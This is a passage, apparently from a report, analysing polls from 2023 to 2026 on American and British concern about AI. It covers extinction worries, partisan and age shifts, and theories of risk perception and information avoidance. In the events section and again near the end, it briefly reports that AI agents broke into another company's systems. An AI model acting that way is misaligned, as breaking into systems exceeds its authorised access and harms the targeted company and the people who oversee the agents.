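| Reuters/Ipsos | AI is having a negative impact on society | August 2026: 36%; September 2026: 39% |

### Concern about extinction

In April 2023, when YouGov (2023) first asked about AI causing the end of the human race, 46% of 20,810 adults were concerned. That November, the figure was 43% in a poll of 1,989 adults (YouGov, 2023). It was down to 36% a year later, according to Nanji's summary of YouGov's results, *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* Concern then rose from 37% in March 2025 to 43% in June (YouGov, 2025). By April 2026 YouGov had it at 45%, one point below the first result.

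Some of these movements may be due to chance. The margin of error on a change between two polls is the square root of the sum of their squared margins, so it is larger than the margin on either poll alone. YouGov's polls of about 1,100 people each have a margin of about 4 points, so a change between two of them has a margin of √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7 points. The six-point rise in the spring of 2025 only just exceeds that, and the two-point rise since then is well within it. Chance is unlikely to explain either the overall ten-point fall in concern or the nine-point recovery that followed.

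The share of people who were unsure also changed, from 13% in April 2023 to 11% that November and 18% in April 2026. Among those who gave an opinion, 53% were concerned in April 2023, 48% in November 2023 and 54% in April 2026, so concern on this measure has also returned to about its starting level. The share of adults who were very worried has not grown either. It was 19% in April 2023, 16% in June 2025 and 18% in April 2026.

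YouGov changed both where the question appeared and whom it polled. In April 2023 the question came straight after the one about pausing AI. In April 2026 it was the last of 30 published questions about AI, and respondents had already rated their concern about harms such as deepfakes, surveillance and weapons. The early polls covered all adults, while the 2025 and 2026 polls covered adult citizens. These differences probably don't account for a ten-point fall, because YouGov got 46% again when it moved the question and switched to citizens in a second poll in April 2023.

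*Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares YouGov's September 2026 results with those from 2023. Concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals and barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%. Liberals make up roughly a quarter of American adults, so their 19-point rise adds almost five points to the national figure. Unless moderates became less concerned, the national figure in September was probably close to half, which would be the highest in the series.

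### Why the other series look different

In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023 and has stayed close to that since. Pew Research Center (2026) reports that the rise among people aged 30 and over came mainly between 2021 and 2023. Of these pollsters, only Pew has data from before ChatGPT. The YouGov and Gallup series begin in 2023, after the first rise, so they could show the later fall but not that rise.

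Pew's 2021 figure is not perfectly comparable with its later ones. Roser notes that Pew asked that year about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and gave recognising speech or pictures as examples of what they do. That may have sounded less threatening than "AI" does now.

Concern fell and then rose in Gallup's polls, as it did in YouGov's. The share who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39%. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) shows other attitudes becoming more negative at the same time. Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly rose for two years to 31% in 2025, then fell to 27%. The share expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country rose from 73% to 79% in a year.

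It is harder to explain why Gallup's figure dipped while Pew's barely moved, because both pollsters offer a middle answer. Gallup asks people to weigh AI's harm against its good, while Pew asks how they feel about its growing use. Someone who tried a chatbot in 2024 and came to no harm might have given Gallup a milder answer but still felt uneasy about AI's growing use. This is a guess that no poll has tested.

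Polls disagree about how much concern had risen by 2026, and the timing of their earlier surveys may partly explain why. Quinnipiac's figure rose 11 points from April 2025 to March 2026 (Bloomberg, *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them*, 2026), while Pew's rose only two points from June 2025 to June 2026. YouGov's polls fit both results. Its extinction figure in April 2026 was eight points higher than in March 2025, but only two points higher than in June 2025. Much of the increase seems to have come in the spring of 2025, so a pollster whose earlier survey was in June would have missed it. But there were few surveys and their questions differed, so this could be a coincidence.

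Workers' concern about their own jobs barely changed between July 2023 and April 2026, while concern about extinction fell and recovered. When YouGov asked workers whether they were concerned that AI would cost them their job, hours or pay, 35% said they were in July 2023, 34% in August 2024, 35% in June 2025 and 36% in April 2026. Workers' expectations for their own industry changed more than either concern. The share who thought AI would reduce the number of jobs in it fell from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025, then rose to 41% in April 2026. Only about half of each sample is employed, so these figures have a larger margin of error, but the 17-point fall is too big to be chance.

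Public concern about AI therefore includes several worries that can rise or fall separately. A person may become more worried about AI's effect on the country without becoming more worried about her own job.

### Events and their dates

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In March 2023 technology leaders published their open letter calling for a pause. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and the heads of leading AI companies signed it.

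In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into another company's systems. In early September a researcher at Anthropic publicly resigned over the danger to humanity, and Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, warned of possible extinction within a decade. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then argued for slowing down. According to The Blaze, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI agreed that companies should pace development. That month Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. President Trump rejected the idea and said America should lead the AI race. On 15 September Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, headlined a forum in Washington that called for stronger action (Common Dreams).

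The timing of the polls rules out some explanations for changes in concern. Quinnipiac's 11-point rise was complete by March 2026 and Gallup's eight-point rise by early May, so neither the summer's disclosure nor September's warnings can have caused them. The extinction statement cannot explain the 46% that YouGov found in April 2023, because it came out almost two months later. YouGov found slightly less concern in November than in April. Concern may have jumped in June and faded by the autumn, but YouGov's series has no reading between April and November that would show this.

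In Pew's December 2022 survey, which began about two weeks after ChatGPT's release, public concern was only one point higher than in 2021. It jumped over the next eight months, when tens of millions of people tried the program, newspapers covered it constantly, and prominent researchers began to warn about it. Pew's data can't separate the effects of these influences.

Reuters and Ipsos are the only pollsters in the table who asked the same question shortly before and shortly after the warnings of September 2026. The share who saw AI as having a negative impact on society rose from 36% to 39%, which The Straits Times described as the highest since the question was first asked in March. The rise could be chance, because each poll has a margin of error of about 3 points, which makes the margin on the change about 4.2 points. Belief that AI could endanger humanity also stayed near its August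 2025 level. Yet 69% said they had followed the AI companies' calls for a slowdown.

Even a large rise in concern in September would not have shown which event caused it. The resignation, the companies' statements, the Sanders bill and the midterm election campaign all fell within a few weeks, and there was no comparison group of Americans who had heard none of it. Interviewing the same people twice can bring pollsters closer to an answer, because it removes the risk that an apparent change comes from drawing a different sample. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) interviewed the same 1,241 adults in February and March and again in June and July, but it finished both rounds before September.

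Another approach is to ask people how the news affected them. LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* reports a September poll by Opinium in which almost one in four British adults said they had stopped using AI or were using it less because of the warnings. Among people aged 18 to 34, it was about a third. Nearly all of those who had changed their habits had cut back rather than stopped. These answers are weak evidence of what people did, because people are poor judges of why their habits change, and a question that mentions warnings suggests a respectable reason. Records of their AI use before and after the warnings would be better evidence. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* also described worry as rising in Britain after a week of such warnings.

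### Younger adults

Concern has risen most among adults under 30. In Pew's surveys, the share of them who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in June 2026, the first time it was a majority. They had been less concerned than older people and are now about as concerned.

In Gallup's surveys, young adults have gone from being less concerned about AI than the public as a whole to being more concerned. In 2023, 30% of people aged 18 to 29 thought AI did more harm than good, ten points below the national figure. The share fell to 27% in 2024, then rose to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026, eight points above the national figure. The rise among young adults began in 2025, when the public as a whole was least concerned. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of young adults with no trust at all in businesses to use AI responsibly rose from 29% to 41%, and the share expecting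 AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62% to 75%.

About a quarter of the adults who were under 30 in 2023 had turned 30 by 2026, and people who had been 15 to 17 replaced them. If this turnover alone had caused Pew's 13-point rise, the newcomers would have to be about 52 points more concerned than the people they replaced (13 ÷ 0.25). No two age groups in these polls differ by that much, so many young adults must have changed their minds.

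In YouGov's second poll of April 2023, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of people aged 65 and over. Young adults were the most worried about extinction, but they were less likely than others to say that AI did more harm than good. Since then, they have come to dislike AI more in ordinary life, especially at work. Competition for first jobs may be one reason, though older workers have become more pessimistic too. Among people aged 45 to 59, the share expecting fewer jobs rose from 75% to 84% in a year.

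### Liberals and conservatives

In 2023 liberals and conservatives were roughly equally worried about extinction. By September 2026 the gap was 17 points, almost entirely because liberals had become more concerned. Answers to other questions show a similar shift. In June 2026, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans told Pew they were more concerned than excited, and Pew's report said that Democrats were "now" the more worried party. The Associated Press found that the share of Democrats highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment rose from about half in 2025 to two-thirds in 2026.

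The partisan gap is wider when pollsters ask how serious the risks are. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks very serious in mid-September. But the parties differ less on the most extreme belief. In Politico's poll that month, 17% of people on the left and the same share on the right said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, while 26% on the left and 17% on the right chose the next answer down, a significant risk.

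Democrats were already more worried than Republicans before the September warnings. In a March 2026 YouGov poll that asked about "a technology" ending the human race, without naming AI, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned. A likely reason for the change since 2023 is that the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican. President Trump backs fast development, which gives Republicans who trust him a reason to worry less and Democrats who don't a reason to worry more. This would explain why the two sides separated, but not why conservatives' concern held steady instead of falling. Bannon's campaign against AI may have kept some of them worried. Republicans have also become less likely to trust companies with AI. In Gallup's survey, the share who do fell from 41% to 35% in a year, the largest drop of any political group, though it is still the highest.

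### Theories of why concern comes and goes

Researchers were describing cycles in public concern long before ChatGPT. Anthony Downs, an American economist, set out the best-known account in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), which describes an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages:

1. A problem exists and specialists know about it, but the public pays little attention.
2. A dramatic event alarms the public, who believe that society can solve the problem quickly.
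3. People realise what a solution would cost, including benefits that many of them would have to give up.
4. Interest declines as some people get discouraged, some get bored and some push away a thought that frightens them.
5. The issue enters a long period of low attention, with occasional brief revivals, though it keeps more attention than it had at the start.

Downs's theory predicts that concern will rise sharply, fall, and then settle somewhere between the two levels. YouGov's figures fit this pattern well from April 2023 to March 2025 but badly afterwards, because concern climbed back to its earlier peak and has been near it since June 2025, which is long for a brief revival. The fall also came too early to have the cause Downs gave, which was the public realizing what it would have to give up to solve the problem. Americans had not learned this about restricting AI in 2024, since the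 federal government had barely tried to restrict it. Pew's figure barely fell, from 52% in August 2023 to 50% in June 2025.

Downs was writing about attention, however, and these polls measure concern, which could hold steady while attention follows his curve. He also expected some issues, such as pollution, to fade slowly. Two of his reasons also apply to AI, since it threatens nearly everyone and people can blame it on a few rich companies.

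Roger Kasperson, an American geographer, and colleagues argued in *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988) that the public's reaction to a hazard depends on the people and organisations that pass on reports of it. Journalists, scientists, campaigners, officials and friends each repeat part of what they hear and add their own interpretation, which can make the danger seem larger or smaller. A minor accident can cause great alarm if people take it as a sign of worse to come. That alarm can then reduce trust, change habits or lead to new laws, and these effects can reach companies that had nothing to do with the accident.

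If this is right, concern should follow what people hear more closely than the harm they suffer, and the gap in concern between groups that listen to different sources should grow. Much of the evidence on AI fits this. In April 2026, 74% of Americans told YouGov that neither they nor anyone they knew had lost a job, hours or pay to AI, so most cannot have been reacting to such losses. Concern also changed differently among liberals and conservatives, though both lived through the same events. The British people who said they had cut back on AI because of the warnings are an example of the secondary effects Kasperson described, if their answers are accurate.

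The theory has trouble explaining September 2026, when warnings came from inside the AI companies and most Americans followed the story, but the Reuters/Ipsos figure moved by three points at most. Trump's support for fast development may have cancelled out some of the alarm. But the theory is hard to test with explanations like this, because a rise in concern can be put down to people amplifying the risk and a fall to people playing it down. For a proper test, researchers would have to measure the amount and tone of news coverage first, predict the change in concern and then run the poll, and the poll series on AI have too few readings for that.

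In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), Amy Orben, a psychologist who studies how digital technology affects young people, compares fears about radio, television, video games and social media. She describes a cycle in which a new technology spreads, especially among the young, and parents and commentators become alarmed. Politicians ask scientists for answers, but the scientists treat the technology as unlike anything before it, so they start almost from nothing and their evidence arrives too slowly to guide policy. Then another technology appears, the alarm moves to that, and the cycle begins again.

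Orben was mainly explaining why research and policy make so little progress, so her theory is less specific than Downs's about the shape of a poll series. It does imply that people stop worrying about a technology once it is familiar and something newer has come along. The rise in concern after ChatGPT and the fall in 2024 fit that view, but the second rise does not. Americans became more negative about AI between 2024 and 2026, while the share who considered themselves knowledgeable about it grew from 64% to 70% and nothing newer replaced it.

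The people raising the alarm are also different. In Orben's examples, older adults worry about a technology's effects on young people. With AI, young people have become more negative about a technology they use themselves, and some of the loudest warnings come from people who build it. Orben's account could still hold if the agents of 2026 count as a new technology with its own cycle, separate from that of the chatbots of 2023. But if every improvement in AI can start a new cycle, the theory can't predict when concern will fall.

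## How the same person can be alarmed and reassured

National concern about AI can rise and fall even if few people change their minds, because many people hold favourable and unfavourable views of it at the same time. Psychologists call this ambivalence. *Conditional Values* (2026), a paper on the beliefs behind attitudes to AI, describes a questionnaire that Schepman and Rodway built in 2020 to measure those attitudes. They found that the same person can score high on both positive and negative attitudes. Their later work linked positive attitudes to trust in general and negative ones to distrust of corporations.

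Most people say AI is both risky and beneficial when a survey lets them give both answers. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2025 survey that asked 2,519 American adults how risky AI would be for society and, separately, how beneficial. About 86% called it at least somewhat risky and 75% at least somewhat beneficial. Those shares add up to 161%, so at least 61% must have given both answers.

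### Bad for society, good for me

Many polls allow only one answer, but they still find a gap between what people expect for the country and what they expect for themselves. In the October 2026 poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, 57% called AI bad for society. But 50% called it good for them personally and 49% called it bad, according to The Pulse of NH. These totals don't show how many people hold both views, which could be as few as 7% of Americans (57 + 50 − 100) or as many as 50%. People also showed little enthusiasm for AI in their own lives, with 15% calling it extremely bad for them and 3% extremely good.

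In the Wisconsin survey by Eom and colleagues, the gap came from people expecting AI to endanger them less than it would endanger others, not from expecting to benefit more. About 49% gave AI one of the top two risk ratings for society, 35% did so for the average American and 24% for themselves. Expected benefits hardly varied, with about a quarter giving one of the top two ratings in each case.

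Some of this is reasonable, because the risk to society can exceed the risk to the average person. AI could damage elections or the courts, for example, without doing much harm to any one voter. But respondents also rated the risk to themselves lower than the risk to the average American, with means of 2.8 and 3.2 on a scale from 1 to 5. People can't all be safer than average, so if the sample represents the country, its members either underrate their own risk or overrate everyone else's.

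Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* suggests that the gap may also come from the answers people could choose. Respondents in the ABC poll had to choose between good and bad, so some of the 50% who called AI good for them may have meant only that it had done them no harm. In the Fox News poll, from April 2026, voters could also say that AI made no difference. When asked about their own lives, 43% chose that answer, while 30% said AI hurt and 26% said it helped. When asked about people's daily lives in general, 28% said it made no difference, 38% said it hurt and 33% said it helped. Slightly more voters saw harm than help in both cases.

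In September, CBS News found that more workers expected AI to make their jobs easier than harder, though they also tended to expect it to reduce the number of jobs. Both can be true, since an employer may need fewer people once the work is easier.

### Using AI without approving of it

Gottfried and colleagues found in Pew's surveys that the share of American adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in February 2026. Pew changed the question in between, so the true increase may be larger or smaller. In the 2026 survey, 16% of adults expected AI to have a positive effect on society over the next 20 years, and 40% expected a negative one. Even if everyone in that 16% used chatbots, another 33% of adults, or about two-thirds of users, would be using them without expecting a positive effect on society. Many of these users may expect good and bad effects in equal measure.

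People have practical reasons to use a technology they distrust. In the same survey, 30% of adults said chatbots helped their productivity and 5% said chatbots hurt it. An office worker whose colleagues all use AI may also feel she has little choice. Use is therefore a poor measure of approval. Quinnipiac University likewise found in March that Americans were using AI more while their views of it became more negative.

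Anthropic (2026) asked 51,993 people aged 16 and over about their hopes and fears in a survey that YouGov ran on its opt-in panel in November and December 2025. Anthropic sells AI, so it benefits if the public connects AI with medical cures or believes that people worry less once they use AI. But it also published unflattering results, including that only 15% of respondents trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution listed.

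In that survey, 48% put curing diseases such as cancer among their top three hopes for AI, and 64% were worried about job loss, so at least 12% had both that hope and that fear. Anthropic warns against comparing the two figures, and they do not show that fear outweighs hope. People could pick only three hopes from a list of 17, but they could flag as many of the 20 harms as they liked, and anyone at least somewhat worried about a harm was counted. Asking everyone for three hopes may also have led people who had few to name some anyway.

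### A survey answer as a sample of thoughts

In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the American political scientist John Zaller argued that most people answer polls from a store of considerations, many of them conflicting, rather than from a finished opinion on each issue. A consideration is a single thought that could push an answer one way or the other. People hear some of the messages around them, reject those they recognise as clashing with their political loyalties, and keep the rest. When a pollster calls, they answer from whatever comes to mind, and recent thoughts come to mind most easily.

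Interviews with people who took the Associated Press's October 2026 poll illustrate these considerations. Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* quotes a truck driver in Minnesota who pictured self-driving trucks on the motorway day and night and also mentioned the film *Terminator*. Another respondent could honestly have given either answer to a question with two options, since she called AI "wonderful for certain applications" but also said that people would overuse it, lose personal connections and become lazy.

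To illustrate Zaller's account, suppose a woman has ten considerations about AI, six alarming and four reassuring. When a pollster calls, three come to mind at random, and she answers with the majority. Of the 120 possible sets of three, 20 contain three alarming considerations and 60 contain two, so she gives an alarmed answer two times in three. If the pollster calls a month later and three considerations again come to mind at random, the chance that her two answers disagree is 2 × 2/3 × 1/3, or four in nine, even though she has not changed her mind.

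If she hears and remembers two more alarming stories, eight of her twelve considerations are alarming. Of the 220 possible draws, 168 then have an alarming majority, so the chance of an alarmed answer rises to about 76%. In a poll of thousands of people like her, the share giving an alarmed answer would rise by about ten points, although each of them would still have all four reassuring thoughts. It would fall back once they forgot the stories. The swings in YouGov's figures on extinction were about that size. In reality, people recall recent news more easily, so fresh stories probably have a larger and briefer effect than in this example.

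The wording of a question can matter even more. If the question brings one of her six alarming thoughts to mind and she draws the other two at random, she has an 83% chance of giving an alarmed answer. The chance is 42% if the question brings up a reassuring thought instead, such as a cure for cancer.

### Asking the same people twice

A panel, which interviews the same people more than once, can show whether individuals alternate in this way. Separate polls can't, because opposite changes can cancel out in the total. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,241 adults in the spring of 2026 and again in the summer, the share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country fell by 1.4 points, well within the margin of error. Individual answers were less steady than the total, with a correlation of 0.64 between the two rounds, where 1 means that the first answer perfectly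 predicts the second and 0 means that it doesn't help at all.

Annenberg's correlation of 0.64 between two interviews shows that people differ in lasting ways. If everyone had the same six alarming and four reassuring thoughts, each answer would be a new draw from the same mixture, and the correlation would be zero. If half the people had seven alarming thoughts out of ten and the other half had three, the first group would give an alarmed answer 82% of the time and the second group 18%, and the correlation would be 0.40. If the numbers were eight and two, the correlation would be 0.75. Annenberg's result lies between these, which fits a public where most people lean clearly one way but have some thoughts that point the other way. The comparison is rough because Annenberg offered five answers instead of two.

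Some of the inconsistency comes from people misreading a question, ticking the wrong box or changing their minds, rather than from ambivalence. Even answers about how often people had used AI in the past month had a correlation of only 0.66 between interviews, though people's use can change in that time.

A third interview would help distinguish between these explanations. If people hold the same mix of thoughts throughout but different ones come to mind each time, their first and third answers should agree about as well as their first and second. If they are changing their minds for good, agreement should weaken as time passes.

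Another way to test Zaller's account is to have people consider both sides and see whether their answers change. In *Why (not) use AI?* (2025), participants judged whether a use of AI was acceptable, weighed its harms and benefits, and then judged it again. The overall shift was small enough that chance could explain it (p = 0.068). Participants became less accepting of an AI lifestyle coach and more confident in their judgments of AI medical advice. This is weak evidence either way, because only 20 people were assigned to medical advice and a study that tests many uses is likely to find a few differences by chance.

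### How feeling shapes judged danger

Some considerations have more force than others, although Zaller's account treats them as things to count. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the American psychologist Paul Slovic described two qualities that shape how people see a hazard. One is dread, which is strongest when a hazard seems uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal. The other is unfamiliarity, which is strongest when a hazard is new, hard to observe and slow to show its effects. Dread in particular was associated with judging a hazard riskier and wanting more strongly to see it regulated.

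How dangerous and unfamiliar AI seems depends on what a person pictures. An AI system that escapes human control would be catastrophic and unlike anything they have experienced, while the chatbot on their phone is familiar and they can close it. The same person may sincerely give different answers about "AI" if they think of the chatbot on one occasion and the uncontrolled system on another.

How people feel about a technology can also shape their judgments of both its risks and its benefits. *The affect heuristic* (Slovic, Finucane and colleagues, 2007) describes a mental shortcut in which people consult their "affect", a conscious or unconscious sense that something is good or bad, instead of weighing risks and benefits separately. People who like a technology will then judge it useful and safe, while those who dislike it will judge it useless and dangerous. In reality, riskier technologies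 are often more useful, since people have little reason to keep one that is both dangerous and useless.

*The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) reports two experiments that tested the idea. In one, time pressure, which leaves less room for analysis, strengthened people's tendency to judge risky things as less beneficial. In the other, people rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read a text about only the risks or only the benefits, and rated both again. Reading about one changed their ratings of the other.

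In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022) used the original texts to repeat the second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. The table gives the average change in the 1-to-10 rating that each text did not address.

| What the text described | Rating it did not address | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | Benefit | −1.01 |
| Low risk | Benefit | +0.74 |
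| High benefit | Risk | −0.62 |
| Low benefit | Risk | −0.14 |

Three of the four texts had the effect that the theory predicts. The text describing low benefits should have made the technology seem riskier but did not. Efendic and colleagues also point out that the experiment does not prove that feeling is the cause. A reader who learns that nuclear power is safe might reason that competent people run it, so it must also be useful.

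If people respond to AI in the same way, an article about a new cancer treatment could make a reader less afraid of losing control of AI, even though it contains no information about control. A frightening story about AI could likewise make her doubt that AI will help cure diseases.

*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that people link the risks and benefits of AI. The researchers asked 1,100 people in Germany to rate 15 statements each, from a set of 71, about what AI might do in the next decade. On average, people saw less benefit in the statements they thought riskier, with a correlation of −0.52. Their ratings of how likely a statement was to come true were not significantly related to how risky, useful or welcome they found it.

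These results fit the affect heuristic but don't prove it. Some of the statements describe outcomes that are both dangerous and useless to most people, such as criminals misusing AI, so a careful analyst's ratings would show the same pattern. The correlation is also between the statements' average ratings, which reveal little about how closely one person's judgments of risk and benefit are related. Even among the averages, differences in risk account for only about 27% of the differences in benefit (0.52²). For example, people thought it fairly safe but useless for AI to create valuable art.

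Other research finds the link missing or reversed. *Beyond Risk Reduction*, a study of trust in AI based on evidence from China, cites a growing number of findings that people see AI as high in both risk and benefit. In *Ethical concerns toward medical artificial intelligence and acceptance intentions*, people who saw more risk in medical AI had a more favourable attitude to it, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. The researchers advise caution because their model contained several closely related measures, which can distort the link between any two of them. Still, a patient whose life could be saved by a system may well both value it and think hard about its dangers because so much is at stake. Feelings probably influence how people judge AI while still allowing them to be both hopeful and afraid.

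### What reassures people

Familiarity is the best-documented source of reassurance. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that light users of AI were 14 points less likely than non-users to expect it to have a negative effect on the country, and heavy users were 25 points less likely. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for party, age, gender, education, income, race and religion. When they considered both use and how much people had heard about AI, only use predicted a less negative outlook. *Between AI fear and digital agency*, which surveyed 1,800 people about AI that produces realistic text and images, also found that people who were good with technology saw less risk and that unfamiliarity was associated with more fear.

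Use probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because people who like AI are also quicker to start using it. Even if it did, growing use would have little effect on national opinion. Chatbot use rose by 16 points between Pew's surveys. If each new user became 14 to 25 points less likely to expect harm, as the gaps between Annenberg's groups suggest, the national figure would fall by only two to four points. Bad news could easily outweigh that, so it is not surprising that Gallup found attitudes cooling while use grew.

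Disagreement among experts can also be comforting, though it often shouldn't be. If one expert puts the chance of human extinction at 10%, another puts it at zero, and a listener trusts them equally, a reasonable estimate for her is 5%. That is lower than the first expert's figure but still very high for a risk of extinction. If she instead concludes that nobody knows and acts as if the chance were zero, she is siding with the second expert without any reason to.

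Officials can reassure people by dismissing a danger. President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax" and has said technology leaders signed a "constitution" to police themselves. In the ABC poll, 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of human extinction, compared with 34% of independents and 40% of Democrats. This gap fits Zaller's account, in which people more readily accept messages from their own side, but the poll can't show that Trump's words caused it.

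Predictions that seem to have failed probably also reassure people. How much they should reassure people depends on what the forecaster said. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance of catastrophe within ten years, spread evenly over the decade. After one quiet year, the chance of catastrophe in the remaining nine years is 0.09 ÷ 0.99, or about 9.1%. The quiet year is only weak evidence of safety, so someone who stops worrying after it is mostly responding to something else.

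Habit may also reassure people, because a technology they are used to seems ordinary even when they have no evidence that it is less likely to cause harm. A worker who uses AI every day and sees it fail at half her tasks has some evidence about whether it will soon replace her, but she has learned almost nothing about whether people could control a far more capable system.

If people worry less about AI because of what they learn from using it, use should reduce the fears that experience can test and leave the others unchanged. In Anthropic's survey, 54% of people who used AI at work every day were worried about job loss, compared with 70% of people who did not use it at all. That difference could reflect what the daily users had seen at work. But the 6% of Americans who used AI daily both at work and at home were less worried than the general public about every harm on the list, including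 harms such as terrorism that they would learn little about from everyday use. Anthropic thinks this probably reflects the outlook of early adopters, who may have been less worried from the start.

In Anthropic's results, the people who relied on AI most were not the most worried about depending on it, which fits an explanation based on habit better than one based on evidence. Anthropic asked people whether they worried that AI would leave them unable to think for themselves, and how much disruption they would feel if it disappeared tomorrow. Roughly a fifth of the 56% who worried expected significant disruption, compared with a third of the 44% who did not. By these rounded figures, more than half of the people who expected significant disruption were not worried about dependence. Disruption is an imperfect measure of dependence, since a person can rely on a tool without losing the ability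 to think.

*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed 114 people for over a year. Their self-rated dependence on AI rose, while their positive and negative attitudes to it both weakened. Getting used to AI would explain why both weakened, whereas learning that it was safer than they had thought would explain only the drop in negative attitudes. With so few people and no comparison group, the study can't establish that using AI caused the change. The same weakening did not happen across the United States, where opinion grew more negative in 2026.

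## Why more information can make people look away

People who feel both alarmed and reassured about AI often stop reading about it instead of learning more to settle the question. One explanation is information overload, in which people receive more information than they can process and so make worse decisions or stop making them. Another is information avoidance, in which people choose not to learn something that is freely available and might be useful.

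Some readers want to understand AI but are overloaded by the amount of information, while others could keep up but would rather not know. A shorter, clearer article would help the overloaded readers, but it may do nothing for those avoiding the subject, because they can still skip the article if the subject frightens them.

### Too much to process

*The Concept of Information Overload* (Eppler and Mengis, 2004) reviews about 30 years of research in accounting, marketing, management and information systems. Researchers usually describe the effect of information on decisions as an upside-down U. People make better decisions as they get more information, up to a point, and then worse ones, because they miss relevant items, forget what they read earlier and struggle to tell what matters. In one kind of accounting experiment, people see a varying number of financial figures about a company and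 judge whether it is heading for bankruptcy.

People become overloaded when information would take more time and effort to process than they have. Whether this happens depends on how much information there is, how well it fits together, and how fast it changes. Information about AI is plentiful, fits together poorly, and changes fast.

There is a lot of news about AI risk. In September 2026 alone, a newspaper reader could have seen several warnings from inside the AI companies and a political argument over whether to slow AI development. Much news also reaches people who never looked for it. Pew Research Center's *Why Americans think news habits are changing, in their own words* (2026) reports on nine focus groups with 45 Americans, some of whom said news turned up even when they tried to avoid it. One man described phone alerts he had never signed up for.

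Claims that may conflict take more work because a reader has to compare them as well as remember them. Ten claims make 45 possible pairs and 20 claims make 190, so twice as many claims can mean about four times as many comparisons. Nobody checks every pair, but a reader who hears experts disagree about the chance of extinction has to make some of these comparisons. She also has to judge the speakers' motives, since the head of an AI company who says that AI is dangerous could be giving a sincere warning or boasting about the product.

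The faster AI changes, the sooner people's knowledge of it goes out of date. Suppose a woman learns six facts about AI each week, and a tenth of what she knows becomes outdated in the same time. The number of current facts she knows will level off at 60, when she loses as many each week as she gains. If a fifth becomes outdated each week, it will level off at 30, even though she reads just as much. Someone who worked to understand chatbots in 2023 had learned little that would explain how AI agents broke into another company's systems in 2026.

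These sums only illustrate the idea. The research that Eppler and Mengis reviewed deals largely with managers, accountants and shoppers, so it can't show how much information about AI is too much for an ordinary reader. Many people may have so little information that more would still help them. Participants in an experiment also have to use what the researcher gives them, while a newspaper reader can stop reading. Overload may therefore lead the public to give up early more often than to decide badly.

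### Not wanting to know

Two reviews, both titled *Information Avoidance*, cover much of the research on people who choose not to know. In the earlier one, the psychologist Kate Sweeny and colleagues (2010) give three main reasons: the information might force people to give up a belief they value, oblige them to do something they don't want to, or make them feel bad. Delaying the information also counts as avoidance, as when a patient keeps putting off the call for her test results.

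All three reasons could apply to AI. A programmer may skip an article about automation because, if he believed it, he would have to retrain. A person who enjoys using a chatbot may not want to read about its harms because she might then feel she should stop. Someone else may avoid news about AI risk because worrying about it would keep them awake.

In the later review, Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein (2017) approach the subject from economics. Avoidance is a puzzle in standard theory because free information can't make a person worse off if she can always ignore it. They collect evidence that people avoid it anyway, whether by refusing to look, letting their attention wander, interpreting bad news in a convenient way, or forgetting it. By that definition, a person can sit through a whole film about AI risk and still avoid the information in it.

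Investors provide some of the clearest evidence, because computers record when they log in. In *The Ostrich Effect*, Karlsson, Loewenstein and Seppi (2009) found that both Scandinavian and American investors checked their portfolios more often when markets were rising than when they were flat or falling. Information overload is unlikely to explain this, since an account balance is a single number and is no harder to read after a bad week.

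The investors presumably knew from the news that the market had fallen, but by not logging in they avoided learning exactly how much they themselves had lost. In the same way, a person may accept in general that AI is dangerous and still avoid a film that would make the danger vivid and personal. The finding could also mean that investors log in during good weeks because they enjoy looking at their gains. Both probably happen, and login records alone can't separate the two effects.

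A simple rule captures the main idea. A person avoids information when

V < D

where V is the value she expects it to have for her decisions and D is the distress she expects from knowing it. V is the probability that the information will change what she does, multiplied by how much better off the change would make her.

The Minnesota truck driver who worried about self-driving trucks said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it", according to a Los Angeles Times report on the Associated Press's October 2026 poll. A woman who shares that belief might be deciding whether to watch an hour-long programme about AI risk. Suppose she thinks it has a 60% chance of leaving her more worried, which would lower her well-being by 10 points, and a 40% chance of reassuring her, which would raise it by 5. She would then expect a net loss of 4 points from watching (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5).

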